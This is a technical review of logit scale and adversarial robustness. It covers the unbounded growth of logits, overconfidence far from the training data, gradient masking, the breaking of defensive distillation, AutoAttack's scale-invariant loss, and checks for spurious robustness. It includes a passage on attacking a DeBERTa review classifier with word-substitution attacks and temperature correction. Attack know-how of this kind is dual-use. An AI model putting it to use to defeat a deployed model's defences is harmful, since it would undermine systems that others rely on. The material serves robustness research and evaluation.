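If fragile patterns predict the labels, capping the logits does not remove them. Rescaling a trained network's logits does not change its predictions. Even when the cap is in place from the start of training, the fragile patterns remain as predictive as before, so using them still lowers the loss. A cap could help if the network reached it with robust features alone and then gained little by adding fragile ones, but the cap itself does not favour robust features.

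Under superposition, the angles between features matter more than their lengths, so bounding the logits would improve robustness only if it made training rearrange the features. Stevinson and colleagues trained their vision transformers with label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class slightly below 1, so the loss is lowest at a finite logit gap. The networks' accuracy still fell to 13.8% or less under attacks with a quarter of the usual perturbation budget. Smoothing did not make the networks robust, but without matching networks trained on ordinary labels, we can't tell whether it helped a little.

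Bounding the logits might help more with Nakkiran's black and white images. There the network became fragile late in training, as the loss on mislabelled images was pushed towards zero, and a bound might weaken that push. The network could still become fragile, because it can fit every wrong label with small logits that change sharply, relative to their size, when the input changes slightly.

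## Why training drives logits up without limit

With two classes, the cross-entropy loss on an image depends only on its logit gap m:

loss = ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

The loss is 0.693 when the two logits are equal, 0.0067 when the gap m between them is 5, and 0.000045 when m is 10. It never reaches zero, because e⁻ᵐ is positive for every finite m. Widening the gap always lowers the loss, so no finite gap is optimal. The incentive to widen it fades quickly, though. The slope of the loss is −1/(1 + eᵐ), so a small increase in the gap lowers the loss about 150 times less at m = 10 than at m = 5.

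Once a network classifies every training image correctly, training can keep lowering the loss without the network learning anything new about the images. Multiplying the last layer's weights and constants by 1.1 widens every gap by 10% and reduces the loss on every image. If an image were misclassified, this would raise its loss, which is roughly the size of the gap in favour of the wrong class. When the network gets every image right, p is 1 and the earlier formula for the best gap, ln(p / (1 − p)), has no finite value.

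### Growth with the logarithm of training time

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) derives how fast the weights of a linear classifier grow. It assumes that the training data are separable, meaning that some weight vector w* gives every example a score with the correct sign. Moving any weights slightly in the direction of w* shifts every example's score in the correct direction and lowers every loss, so the gradient of the loss is never zero at finite weights. Gradient descent with small enough steps drives the gradient toward zero, so the weights must grow without limit.

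The growth is slow because the gradient shrinks as the gaps widen. At a large gap g, the loss and its slope both have a size of about e⁻ᵍ, so the gap grows at a rate proportional to e⁻ᵍ. The logarithm of time grows in just this way. Soudry and colleagues proved that after t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ · ln t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every training example a gap of at least 1, and the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t. Going from a thousand steps to a million doubles the first term, while the loss falls about a thousandfold. Cross-entropy with more than two classes leads to the same logarithmic growth.

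The direction of ŵ puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example. In one of the paper's demonstrations, ŵ is (0.5, 0.5), and the nearest examples include the points (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) in one class and their mirror images in the other. The gap on these four points grows like ln t, without limit, while their distance from the boundary approaches √2, the largest distance possible. The classifier therefore becomes more robust on its training data as its logits grow. This example shows that growing logits do not always make a classifier fragile, though a network with a hidden layer may not become more robust as its logits grow, as Vardi and colleagues' fragile networks illustrate.

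Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without weight decay for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training data). The theorem does not cover this network, but the weights of its last layer grew roughly as the theory predicts.

| Epochs | Weight norm | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
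| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

On the validation images, which the network did not train on, the loss more than doubled while the error rate fell. The network made fewer mistakes, but with more confidence. If the wrong class's logit is 5 higher than the correct class's, the loss is about 5, and if it is 10 higher, the loss is about 10, so the loss on each remaining mistake grows with the logits. Soudry and colleagues advised engineers to use the validation error, not the validation loss, to decide when to stop training.

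### How weight decay and early stopping limit the growth

Weight decay adds a penalty to the loss, usually λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. The simplest case has one weight w and one training example with a gap of w. The total loss is ln(1 + e⁻ʷ) + λw²/2, which is lowest where 1/(1 + eʷ) = λw. With λ = 0.0005, a common setting, the gap that minimizes the loss is about 5.8. Making the penalty ten times weaker raises it only to about 7.8. In a deep network the gap depends on the weights of many layers, so the numbers differ, but the penalty still makes the optimum finite.

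Early stopping ends training before the weights have had time to grow. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, studied linear classifiers with at least as many effective parameters as training examples. The inputs were normally distributed, and the labels were partly random, with true probabilities given by a logistic formula. A classifier with this many parameters can fit every training label, including the random ones, so its weights grow as Soudry and colleagues described.

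If training stops at a well-chosen time, the classifier's probabilities approach the true ones as the training set grows. If training never stops, the expected loss on new data rises to infinity, and the error in the probabilities persists. Wu and colleagues also proved that for a broad class of such problems, stopping early gives nearly the best possible error rate with polynomially many examples, while any classifier that fits all the training labels needs exponentially many. The best stopping time in these theorems depends on the true parameters, which are unknown in practice, so the theorems show what careful tuning could achieve but don't provide a rule for when to stop.

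This seems to conflict with the CIFAR-10 run, where the error rate kept falling for thousands of epochs. Label noise probably explains much of the difference. Wu and colleagues assumed that a constant share of labels is unpredictable, so a model can fit them all only by memorising noise. CIFAR-10's labels are fairly clean. In both cases, though, long training makes the predicted probabilities more extreme on examples the model gets wrong.

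Early stopping and weight decay have similar effects on a linear classifier. Wu and colleagues compared the weights at each stopping time with the weights that minimise the loss at each strength of weight decay. When the time and strength are matched, the ratio of the two weight vectors' lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415, and the angle between them is at most 45 degrees. Most image classifiers are trained with one or both remedies, so their logits are large but not extreme.

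### From infinite logits to an infinite Lipschitz constant

In *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness*, Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020) argued for bounding logits because they otherwise grow without limit. They assumed a network flexible enough to assign any logits to any training image, and training that minimises the loss on every image at once. They also assumed that identical images always have the same label.

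Their Theorem 1 states that at least one of the optimal logits for each image is infinite. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the correct class's logit is p − 1, where p is the probability of that class. For any other class, the derivative is that class's probability. All the derivatives are zero only if the correct class has a probability of 1 and the others have 0. Softmax gives a class zero probability only when its logit is infinitely far below another one, so no finite logits make all the derivatives zero.

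The optimal logit function has no finite Lipschitz constant (Corollary 1). For two training images with different labels, say a cat and a ship, the optimal "cat" logit is minus infinity on the ship image but not on the cat image, so it changes by an infinite amount between them. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the ℓ∞ distance between the images is at most 1, and no finite constant can bound an infinite change over a finite distance. In principle, a small perturbation could change the logits drastically.

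Kanai and colleagues pointed out that an infinite slope does not directly imply vulnerability, because the logit gap on the training images is infinite too. Gaps and slopes can grow together without moving any boundary, so a network with an infinite slope can still have its boundaries in the best possible place.

Kanai and colleagues still considered a finite Lipschitz constant desirable, because adversarial examples lie outside the training set, where the theorem does not determine the logits, and because other researchers have made networks more robust by limiting the constant. They concluded that robust models must have finite logits, which they said agrees with the finding by Shafahi and colleagues that adversarial training makes logits smaller. However, this condition is too weak to test for robustness, because every ReLU network with finite weights has a finite Lipschitz constant and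 finite logits on every image.

The networks Kanai and colleagues trained were far from the infinite limit. They measured the largest factor by which each convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 can magnify the ℓ∞ norm of a change in its input. This factor averaged 19.6 across layers after ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 17.1 after adversarial training. They credited weight decay, early stopping and other measures with keeping these factors from becoming extremely large. Growing logits would make a network more fragile only if their slopes grew faster than the gaps between them. Theorem 1 and Corollary 1 do not establish that this happens, and the theory does not cover how a network behaves on new images.

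### Confidence far from the data

Another objection to unbounded logits is that they let a network be nearly certain about inputs unlike anything in its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number makes some class's probability as close to 1 as desired.

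The proof relies on a ReLU network having a finite number of linear regions, each of them convex. A straight line that leaves a convex region never returns to it, so the point αx, which moves along a straight line as α grows, must eventually stay in one region. In that region every logit has the form α · s + a, where the slope s and the constant a differ between classes. The logit with the largest slope eventually exceeds the others by an amount that grows linearly with α.

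Suppose one class has the logit 0.3α − 2 and the only other class has 0.1α + 1. At α = 10, the second class leads by 1. At α = 50, the first class leads by 7 and has a probability of 0.999, and at α = 100 it leads by 17. The theorem requires only that no two classes have identical slopes in any region, a condition that Hein and colleagues expected every normally trained network to meet. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature does not prevent high confidence, because a large enough α still produces it.

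Real images cannot be arbitrarily far away, since their pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so the theorem does not apply directly to them. Hein and colleagues acknowledged this and tested how much of the problem remains. They multiplied images of uniform random noise by increasing factors until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. They then set every out-of-range pixel to the nearest valid value. At least 98.7% of the images still had a confidence above 95%, so the overconfidence extends to valid inputs.

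Noise images that start within the valid range gave a similar result. Hein and colleagues shuffled the pixels of training images or drew pixels at random, then blurred the images. The networks' average confidence in the most likely class ranged from 46% on MNIST to 82.5% on CIFAR-10. When Hein and colleagues used PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 to raise this confidence, it reached 100% on all four datasets. They had trained the networks with weight decay because it reduces overconfidence, but it did not prevent these results.

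Hein and colleagues reduced overconfidence on noise by adding noise images to the training data and penalising confident predictions on them. In a stronger version, they first ran PGD on each noise image to find a nearby image with high confidence, and penalised the confidence on that image instead. This lowered the average confidence on attacked noise to between 1% and 16%, and hardly changed the error rate on ordinary test images. Scaling noise by a large enough factor still produced 99.9% confidence, as the theorem predicts for any ReLU network.

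### Radial basis function networks

A radial basis function (RBF) network does not become confident far from its training data. In the version that Hein and colleagues analysed, the logit of class k is

zₖ(x) = Σ αₖₗ · exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²), summed over the training examples xₗ

Each term is largest when x coincides with a training example and falls towards zero as x moves away. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero, so softmax gives every class nearly the same probability. Hein and colleagues calculated how far the input must be for this to hold. With 10 classes, γ = 1 and weights that differ by at most 100 in total between any two classes, every probability is within 0.01 of 0.1 once the input is at least 2.64 from the nearest training example.

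Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier compared such a network with more linear ones. They gave classifiers trained on MNIST 10,000 inputs, each made of 784 values drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A typical input has a length of 28, the same as an entirely white MNIST image, and about half its values are negative, so it lies well outside the data. They counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 0.5. They repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 inputs.

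| Classifier | Errors on noise | Average confidence in those errors |
|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax, MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with sigmoid outputs, MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Shallow softmax, MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network, MNIST | 0% | no errors |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

Softmax probabilities must add up to 1, so a network with softmax cannot reject all ten digits. Sigmoid outputs give each digit its own probability and can all be low at once. Replacing softmax with sigmoids removed about a third of the errors, so the sum constraint explains part of the problem. The rest comes from logits that keep growing with distance. The shallow softmax classifier, which has no hidden layers, still made errors on most of the noise, so the errors don't require depth either.

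The RBF network misclassified 55.4% of the digits under the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.25, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. A system that sent every uncertain prediction to a person for review would have caught almost all of these mistakes.

RBF networks generalise poorly, so they have not replaced ordinary ones. A unit that responds only near one stored point does not recognise the same digit when it is shifted or written differently. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deeper networks with similar units, but every model that resisted adversarial perturbations had a high error rate on its own training set. Hein and colleagues described finding neural networks with a comparable guarantee as an important open problem.

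### Large logits that softmax hides

Adversarial examples can have far larger logits than any genuine image, and the difference is not visible in the probabilities. In *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) started from a photograph of an arctic fox that a ResNet-50 classified correctly, with a top logit of about 20 and a confidence of 0.99. They altered it until the network labelled it "radio" and then kept going. Three successive versions had top logits of about 100, 500 and 4,000, all with a confidence of 1. The highest logit for any image in the ImageNet validation set was about 52, and the highest for "radio" was about 23.

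The probabilities look identical because computers store numbers with limited precision. In 32-bit arithmetic, when a class's logit exceeds that of its only rival by more than about 17, its softmax probability rounds to exactly 1. Increasing the logit further doesn't change that probability.

An attacker can also produce huge logits while the prediction looks uncertain. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so raising two of them together keeps the confidence moderate. Ozbulak and colleagues altered a picture of an apple until its two highest logits were about 523 and 522, with a confidence of 0.57. The unaltered picture had top logits of about 19 and 16 and a confidence of 0.95. As the attack continued, the adversarial examples fooled a second network more often, although the first network's confidence stayed around 0.6. In these transfer tests, the attack kept pixel values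 valid but did not limit the size of the perturbation, so the results do not show how large the logits can get when the perturbation must be small.

In a follow-up, *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) used the raw logits to detect such inputs. For each class, they found the range containing the middle half of the logits of correctly classified training images. They set a threshold at the top of that range plus k times its width, and flagged any image with a higher logit. With k = 3, the method flagged at most 0.07% of genuine images. Values of k between 2.2 and 4.9, depending on the network, produced no false alarms on the images they tested.

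To estimate how many adversarial examples the method detects, Ozbulak and colleagues took the highest adversarial logit they could produce for each class and calculated what fraction of the range from zero to that value lies above the threshold. The fraction averaged 26% on MNIST, 68% on CIFAR-10 and between 75% and 89% on three ImageNet networks. They presented it as the approximate share of adversarial examples detected, but it doesn't measure how many attacks exceed the threshold. If the threshold is 100 and the highest adversarial logit is 400, the fraction is 75% even if nearly every attack stops at a logit of 50.

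Many attacks stop early. DeepFool, for instance, ends its search as soon as the label changes, which can happen at ordinary logit values. Ozbulak and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker who knows about the threshold can keep the logits below it. They recommended the method as a first check that takes little compute, alongside other defences. Abnormally large logits suggest that an attack continued long after it succeeded, and preventing them would not prevent the original misclassification.

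### Fragile labels and misplaced confidence

Networks can have one of these faults without the other. Adversarial training made Goodfellow and colleagues' maxout network far more robust to the fast gradient sign method, but its average confidence on the examples it still misclassified was 81.4%. The RBF network made frequent mistakes, but with almost no confidence.

Reducing confidence far from the data does not reliably expose adversarial examples near it either. After the stronger form of noise training, the average confidence of Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples fell from 100% to 63%. But a randomly chosen genuine image had higher confidence than a randomly chosen adversarial example only 51% of the time, which is close to chance. The rate was 78% on SVHN and 27% on CIFAR-100.

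The theorem about ReLU networks, the noise tests and the abnormally large logits all concern misplaced confidence, which bounding the logits directly limits. If no two logits can differ by more than 5, for instance, softmax over ten classes cannot give any class a probability above 0.943, however strange the input. The same limit applies to clear photographs, so it does not by itself help a network distinguish them from strange inputs.

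Only the argument from the Lipschitz constant concerns small perturbations, and it depends on the slopes growing faster than the gaps.

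## How logit scale can hide adversarial examples from an attack

Rescaling a network's logits can stop an attack from finding adversarial examples without removing any of them. This is a form of gradient masking, in which gradient-based attacks fail on a model that still has adversarial examples. The flat scores that stalled Biggio and colleagues' first attack on neural networks were an earlier case. Penalties and caps on the logits change their scale, so a defence that uses them can raise measured robust accuracy without making any prediction harder to flip.

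### How large logits erase the gradient

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is

∇loss = (p_y − 1)·∇z_y + Σ pᵢ·∇zᵢ, summed over the rival classes i

where p_y is the probability of the correct class. With only one rival r, this simplifies to (1 − p_y)·(∇z_r − ∇z_y). The size of the loss gradient is then the gradient gap multiplied by the probability that the network does not give to the correct class. The table applies this to the earlier example, with a logit gap of 4 and a gradient gap of 500.

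| Logits multiplied by | Logit gap | 1 − p_y | Size of the loss gradient (ℓ1) | Estimated smallest perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.49 | 2.45 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.018 | 9.0 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 40 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.008 |
| 100 | 400 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷⁴ | 10⁻¹⁶⁹ | 0.008 |

Under an ℓ∞ budget, PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a gradient of 10⁻¹⁴ gives the same step as a gradient of 9. Small gradients are therefore a problem only when rounding changes them. In 32-bit arithmetic, a logit gap of 40 makes p_y exactly 1, so the term for the correct class disappears and the attack follows only the gradient of the rival class's logit. Once the gap exceeds about 104, the rival's probability rounds to zero, so every entry of the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it started.

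Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed that logit scale hid adversarial examples from an attack on a published CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues. They ran 100 steps of PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.031 (about 8/255) and found that the gradient was zero for almost every colour value. Dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss restored the gradients, and the same attack then found many more adversarial examples.

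### Why nearly equal scores also mislead a search

With more than two classes, the scale of the logits also affects the direction of the gradient. The loss gradient is (1 − p_y) times a weighted average of the incorrect classes' logit gradients minus the correct class's logit gradient, with the factor applied to the whole difference. Each incorrect class is weighted by its share of the probability not assigned to the correct class. The attack therefore pushes mostly towards one incorrect class if it is well ahead of the others, and towards all of them if their probabilities are almost equal.

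Suppose a classifier must choose between cat and nine other classes for a picture of a cat. Brightening one pixel raises the dog logit by 3 relative to the cat logit and lowers each of the other eight by 0.5. If dog has 90% of the probability shared among the nine classes, the weighted average change is about +2.65, so the attack brightens the pixel. If all nine have equal weight, the average is (3 − 4)/9, or about −0.11, so the attack darkens the pixel, which moves the image away from the nearest misclassification. An attacker who targets dog and ignores the other eight classes avoids this problem.

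Dividing the logits by a very large number evens out the weights in this way. It also pushes all the probabilities towards the same value, so a black-box attacker who compares them before and after changing the input sees almost no difference.

### Defensive distillation

The best-known defence to fail for these reasons began as a way of compressing networks. In distillation, engineers train a small network to reproduce the probabilities of a large one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, kept both networks the same size and used the method for robustness:

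1. Train a network with its logits divided by a high temperature T before softmax.
2. Record the probabilities it gives each training image at that temperature.
3. Train a second network of the same design on those probabilities instead of the original labels, again at temperature T.
4. Use the second network with the temperature set back to 1.

Papernot and colleagues expected the recorded probabilities to help because they contain information that a plain label leaves out. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1", from which the second network can learn that the two digits look alike. They also calculated that, for fixed logits, raising T makes the probabilities less sensitive to the input. They supposed that training would store this lower sensitivity in the weights, so that it would remain after the temperature was set back to 1, but said this needed further analysis.

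The test of the defence used an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. For each of 100 images, the attack targeted each of the nine wrong labels in turn, changing at most 112 input values.

| Training temperature | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

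Defensive distillation changed clean accuracy by less than 1.4 percentage points. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also worked against the fast gradient sign method.

In the original measurements, the gradients used by the attack had an average size below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at a temperature of 100, compared with 8 images without distillation. Papernot and colleagues took this as evidence of a smoother network. But they computed in 32-bit arithmetic, which cannot store numbers below about 10⁻³⁸ at full precision, so rounding could also explain many of the tiny values.

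### How Carlini and Wagner broke it

The calculation about sensitivity holds the logits fixed, but training changes them. A network that has to produce confident probabilities after its logits are divided by 100 learns logits about 100 times as large. When the temperature is set back to 1, those logits enter softmax undivided. Carlini and Wagner (2016) found in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that the sum of the absolute logits on MNIST averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at a temperature of 100.

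They repaired the few-pixel attack mainly by dividing the logits by T before softmax. The repaired attack produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded on 86% of images for an ordinary network, though they noted having tuned it for distilled networks.

Using the raw logits instead of the softmax output was not enough to fix this attack. The original version weighted changes in all logits equally, so it would reject a pixel that raised the target class's logit by 10 if the same pixel raised the least likely class's logit by 15. Larger logits made this problem worse. An attack can therefore fail even with usable gradients if it optimizes the wrong quantity.

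A month later, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, compared seven quantities that an attack could minimise along with the size of the perturbation. The most effective was the logit difference

max(0, largest logit among the other classes − logit of the target class)

The logit-difference objective reaches zero exactly when the target class's logit equals the highest of the others, and its gradient does not pass through softmax. On MNIST, attacks on randomly chosen target classes needed perturbations about a quarter larger when they used cross-entropy. Even on ordinary networks, the gradient of the cross-entropy objective was about a million times smaller around the original image than near the adversarial example, so no single weighting between the loss and the perturbation's size worked throughout the search.

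When the attack used the logit difference, it succeeded against distilled networks on every image, under each of three measures of perturbation size. The table gives the average perturbation needed for a randomly chosen target class.

| Network and measure | Ordinary training | Distilled at temperature 100 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
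| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value. Their conclusion is fair for MNIST, where perturbation length had a correlation of −0.05 with temperature over the range 1 to 100. On CIFAR-10 the perturbations nearly doubled, so distillation may have had a small effect there. The distilled network still failed at an average change of about six pixel levels, which is within the usual limit on perturbation size.

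They also broke the defence without using its gradients. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary network and kept going until the wrong class's logit was well ahead. When it led by 40, nearly all the examples also fooled the distilled network. A lead of 20 was enough to fool a second ordinary network.

Dividing the logits by T restored the gradients, but the fast gradient sign method still failed on distilled networks, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

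### Rescaling a text classifier

Defensive distillation involves retraining, so it can change the decision boundaries as well as the scale of the logits. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of scale in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. They trained DeBERTa, a language model, to tell positive from negative film reviews, then divided its logits by a constant, which changed its confidence but none of its decisions. They attacked it with four programs that alter words or characters in a review.

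| Attack | Original model | Logits scaled up | Scaled up, attacker corrects the temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 31.39% | 37.71% | 31.39% |
| TextFooler | 17.82% | 54.35% | 17.82% |
| PWWS | 20.42% | 59.29% | 20.45% |
| DeepWordBug | 20.11% | 65.60% | 21.64% |

Rescaling the logits tripled accuracy under TextFooler, although every review that fooled the original model would also have fooled the rescaled one. To correct the temperature, the attacker divides the logits by the constant that makes the model's probabilities best fit a set of labelled reviews, then runs the attack on the result. Raina and colleagues then tested the altered reviews on the unmodified model. The apparent gain in accuracy disappeared under two attacks and almost disappeared under the others.

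Scaling the logits down gave smaller gains, mostly under DeepWordBug, where accuracy rose from 20.11% to 32.18%. The model's average confidence was 50.00007% on clean reviews and 50.00004% on attacked ones. Near 50%, adjacent 32-bit numbers are about 0.000006 percentage points apart, so the two averages differ by only about five rounding steps. Fitting the temperature to labelled reviews did not remove the accuracy gain, but searching directly for the temperature at which the attack worked best lowered accuracy to 21.98%.

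This false robustness can also arise by accident. Raina and colleagues tested a form of adversarial training that rescales gradients to a standard length, which made the model's confidence in every prediction close to 100%. Its accuracy under the TextFooler attack was 56.54%, but fell to 18.36% when the attacker corrected the temperature. The model's developers could easily have mistaken the first figure for real robustness.

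Training at a high temperature improved accuracy under attack somewhat, even after the correction. With a training temperature of 200, accuracy rose from 18.79% to 26.83% under TextFooler and from 21.11% to 35.18% under DeepWordBug, while clean accuracy fell by one percentage point. Raina and colleagues suggest that the high temperature pushes the logits of different classes further apart, which makes a prediction harder to change, but they leave a rigorous explanation to future work. A wider gap helps only if the slopes do not grow equally fast. Since the test-time correction removes the effect of scale, training must have changed something else about the model.

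### A ResNet-50 trained at temperature 100

In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) trained image classifiers at different temperatures without distillation and attacked them at temperature 1. Their results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 show how much a result can depend on the attack. Every attack used a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Training temperature | Clean accuracy | 20 steps of PGD | Carlini–Wagner attack |
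|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 39.79% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 43.35% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% |

At a temperature of 100, PGD lowered the network's accuracy by less than one percentage point, even though the network was not trained on adversarial examples. Its accuracy under PGD was 20 points higher than that of the top-ranked defended network on RobustBench, which faces stronger attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses logit differences, lowered accuracy by 57 points more than PGD did.

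Even 37.32% is probably too high. On the network trained at temperature 1, PGD reduced accuracy to zero while the Carlini–Wagner attack reduced it only to 19.19%, so Carlini–Wagner missed adversarial examples that PGD found. Part of the rise from 19% to 37% could be a real gain in robustness, but these tests don't show how much of it comes from the attack missing adversarial examples.

Xuan and colleagues argue that attacking at temperature 1 leaves the gradients at full strength, so they reflect the network's true sensitivity. But defensive distillation used the same combination of temperatures, and that combination made its gradients vanish. Xuan and colleagues also describe small gradients with no clear direction in their own analysis. They found that images in the high-temperature networks were nearly the same distance from every wrong class, so untargeted PGD had no clear wrong class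 to move them toward.

They state that the networks do not resist targeted attacks, in which the attacker picks the wrong class in advance. They also count as targeted any attack that automatically selects the highest-scoring wrong class. This concession removes most of the claimed robustness, because an attacker is free to choose a target and a successful targeted attack is also a misclassification.

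They also combined a high temperature with adversarial training, and accuracy under PGD rose from 42.63% at temperature 1 to 49.16% at temperature 70. They reported no result for this combination under an attack based on logit differences, so masking could account for the increase.

### AutoAttack and its scale-invariant loss

Using logit differences avoids the rounding in softmax, but the difference still grows and shrinks with the logits, and Croce and Hein noted that extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. They proposed a loss that does not depend on scale at all, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

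DLR = −(z_y − largest rival logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest of all the logits. For the picture with logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and −1 for ship, the DLR loss is −(4 − 2)/(4 + 1) = −0.4. Multiplying the logits by 10 gives −20/50, which is still −0.4, and adding 100 to each logit doesn't change the loss either. In contrast, multiplying the logits by 10 reduces the cross-entropy loss from 0.133 to about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The DLR loss becomes positive only when the model misclassifies the picture.

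The denominator uses the third-largest logit because using the second-largest would make the ratio −1 for every correctly classified image and leave no gradient. In the targeted version, the numerator compares the correct class with a chosen wrong class, and the denominator uses the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits instead of z₍₃₎.

Croce and Hein built this loss into AutoAttack, whose four attacks need no tuning for each new defence:

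- **PGD on the cross-entropy loss**, with an automatic step size. The step starts at twice the budget and halves when progress slows, and the search then resumes from the best point so far.
- **The same form of PGD on the targeted DLR loss**, aimed in turn at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
- **The fast adaptive boundary attack**, which looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches a chosen wrong class.
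- **Square Attack**, a black-box method that makes random changes and uses no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The defence by Atzmon and colleagues has 81.30% accuracy on clean images. Its accuracy was 79.67% under PGD on cross-entropy, 41.16% under PGD on the targeted DLR loss, and 40.22% under all four attacks combined. A defence by Pang and colleagues had 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack and 0% under the targeted DLR attack.

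AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 defended networks without random components. The reduction exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8. Of AutoAttack's four attacks, the targeted DLR attack was within 12 points of the best on every network, while the cross-entropy attack was up to 89 points behind. But Square Attack was the strongest on every MNIST network where the four differed noticeably, so fixing the scale of the loss does not prevent every kind of attack failure.

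*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes multiplying the logits by a random positive factor as a defense against black-box attackers who read a network's scores. Suppose a perturbation narrows the logit gap from 2 to 1.5, but the factor happens to be 0.5 before the change and 2 after it. The attacker sees the gap grow from 1 to 3 and discards a useful step. Attackers who build their adversarial examples on another network do not need the scores. An attacker who receives every class probability at high precision could also cancel the factor by using the logarithms of the probabilities to recover the scaled logit differences, then computing the DLR ratio, which is the same at any scale.

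### Checks for a claim about logits

After breaking defensive distillation, Carlini and Wagner advised designers to find out why an attack fails before crediting the defence. This applies to penalties on large logits, some of which lost most of their reported robustness when other researchers re-evaluated them, and to bounding functions, which can flatten gradients in their own way. Several checks separate a real gain from an effect of scale:

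- **Change the temperature.** Divide the logits by a range of constants, run the attack at each one, and test the resulting images on the original network. Robustness that depends on the constant is not a property of the decision boundaries.
- **Change the loss.** Attack with logit differences or the DLR loss, and aim at each wrong class separately.
- **Inspect the gradients.** Count how many entries are exactly zero. A high count means that PGD is barely searching.
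- **Do without the gradients.** Run a black-box attack such as Square Attack, and try strongly misclassified examples made on an ordinary network.
- **Remove the budget.** An attacker who may set every pixel to any value can replace the picture altogether, so accuracy should fall to 0%. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of networks that read marks on voting ballots, found that one repeated-step attack with an unlimited budget still left 16% accuracy on a small ResNet. The study attributed this to gradient masking under the cross-entropy loss and switched to refining a stronger attack.

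## Penalising large logits during training

Engineers can limit the logits by changing the training loss, without altering the network's design. Label smoothing changes the targets, while logit squeezing and logit pairing add a penalty to the loss. Researchers promoted all three as defences. Label smoothing and logit squeezing had the added advantage of needing no adversarial examples during training.

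### The formulas

Ordinary training gives the correct class a target probability of 1 and every other class 0. Label smoothing moves a fraction s of the target to the K − 1 wrong classes:

correct class: 1 − s; each wrong class: s / (K − 1)

Another common version, used in *MaxSup* (2025), spreads the fraction over all K classes, including the correct one. With ten classes and a fraction of 0.1, the first version gives a target of 0.9 for the correct class and 0.011 for each of the others, and the second gives 0.91 and 0.01.

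Logit squeezing adds a penalty on the logits themselves:

loss = cross-entropy + β‖z‖

Here z holds the logits of every image in a training batch, ‖z‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Logit pairing penalises the difference between the logits of two images:

loss = cross-entropy + λ · average of ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖²

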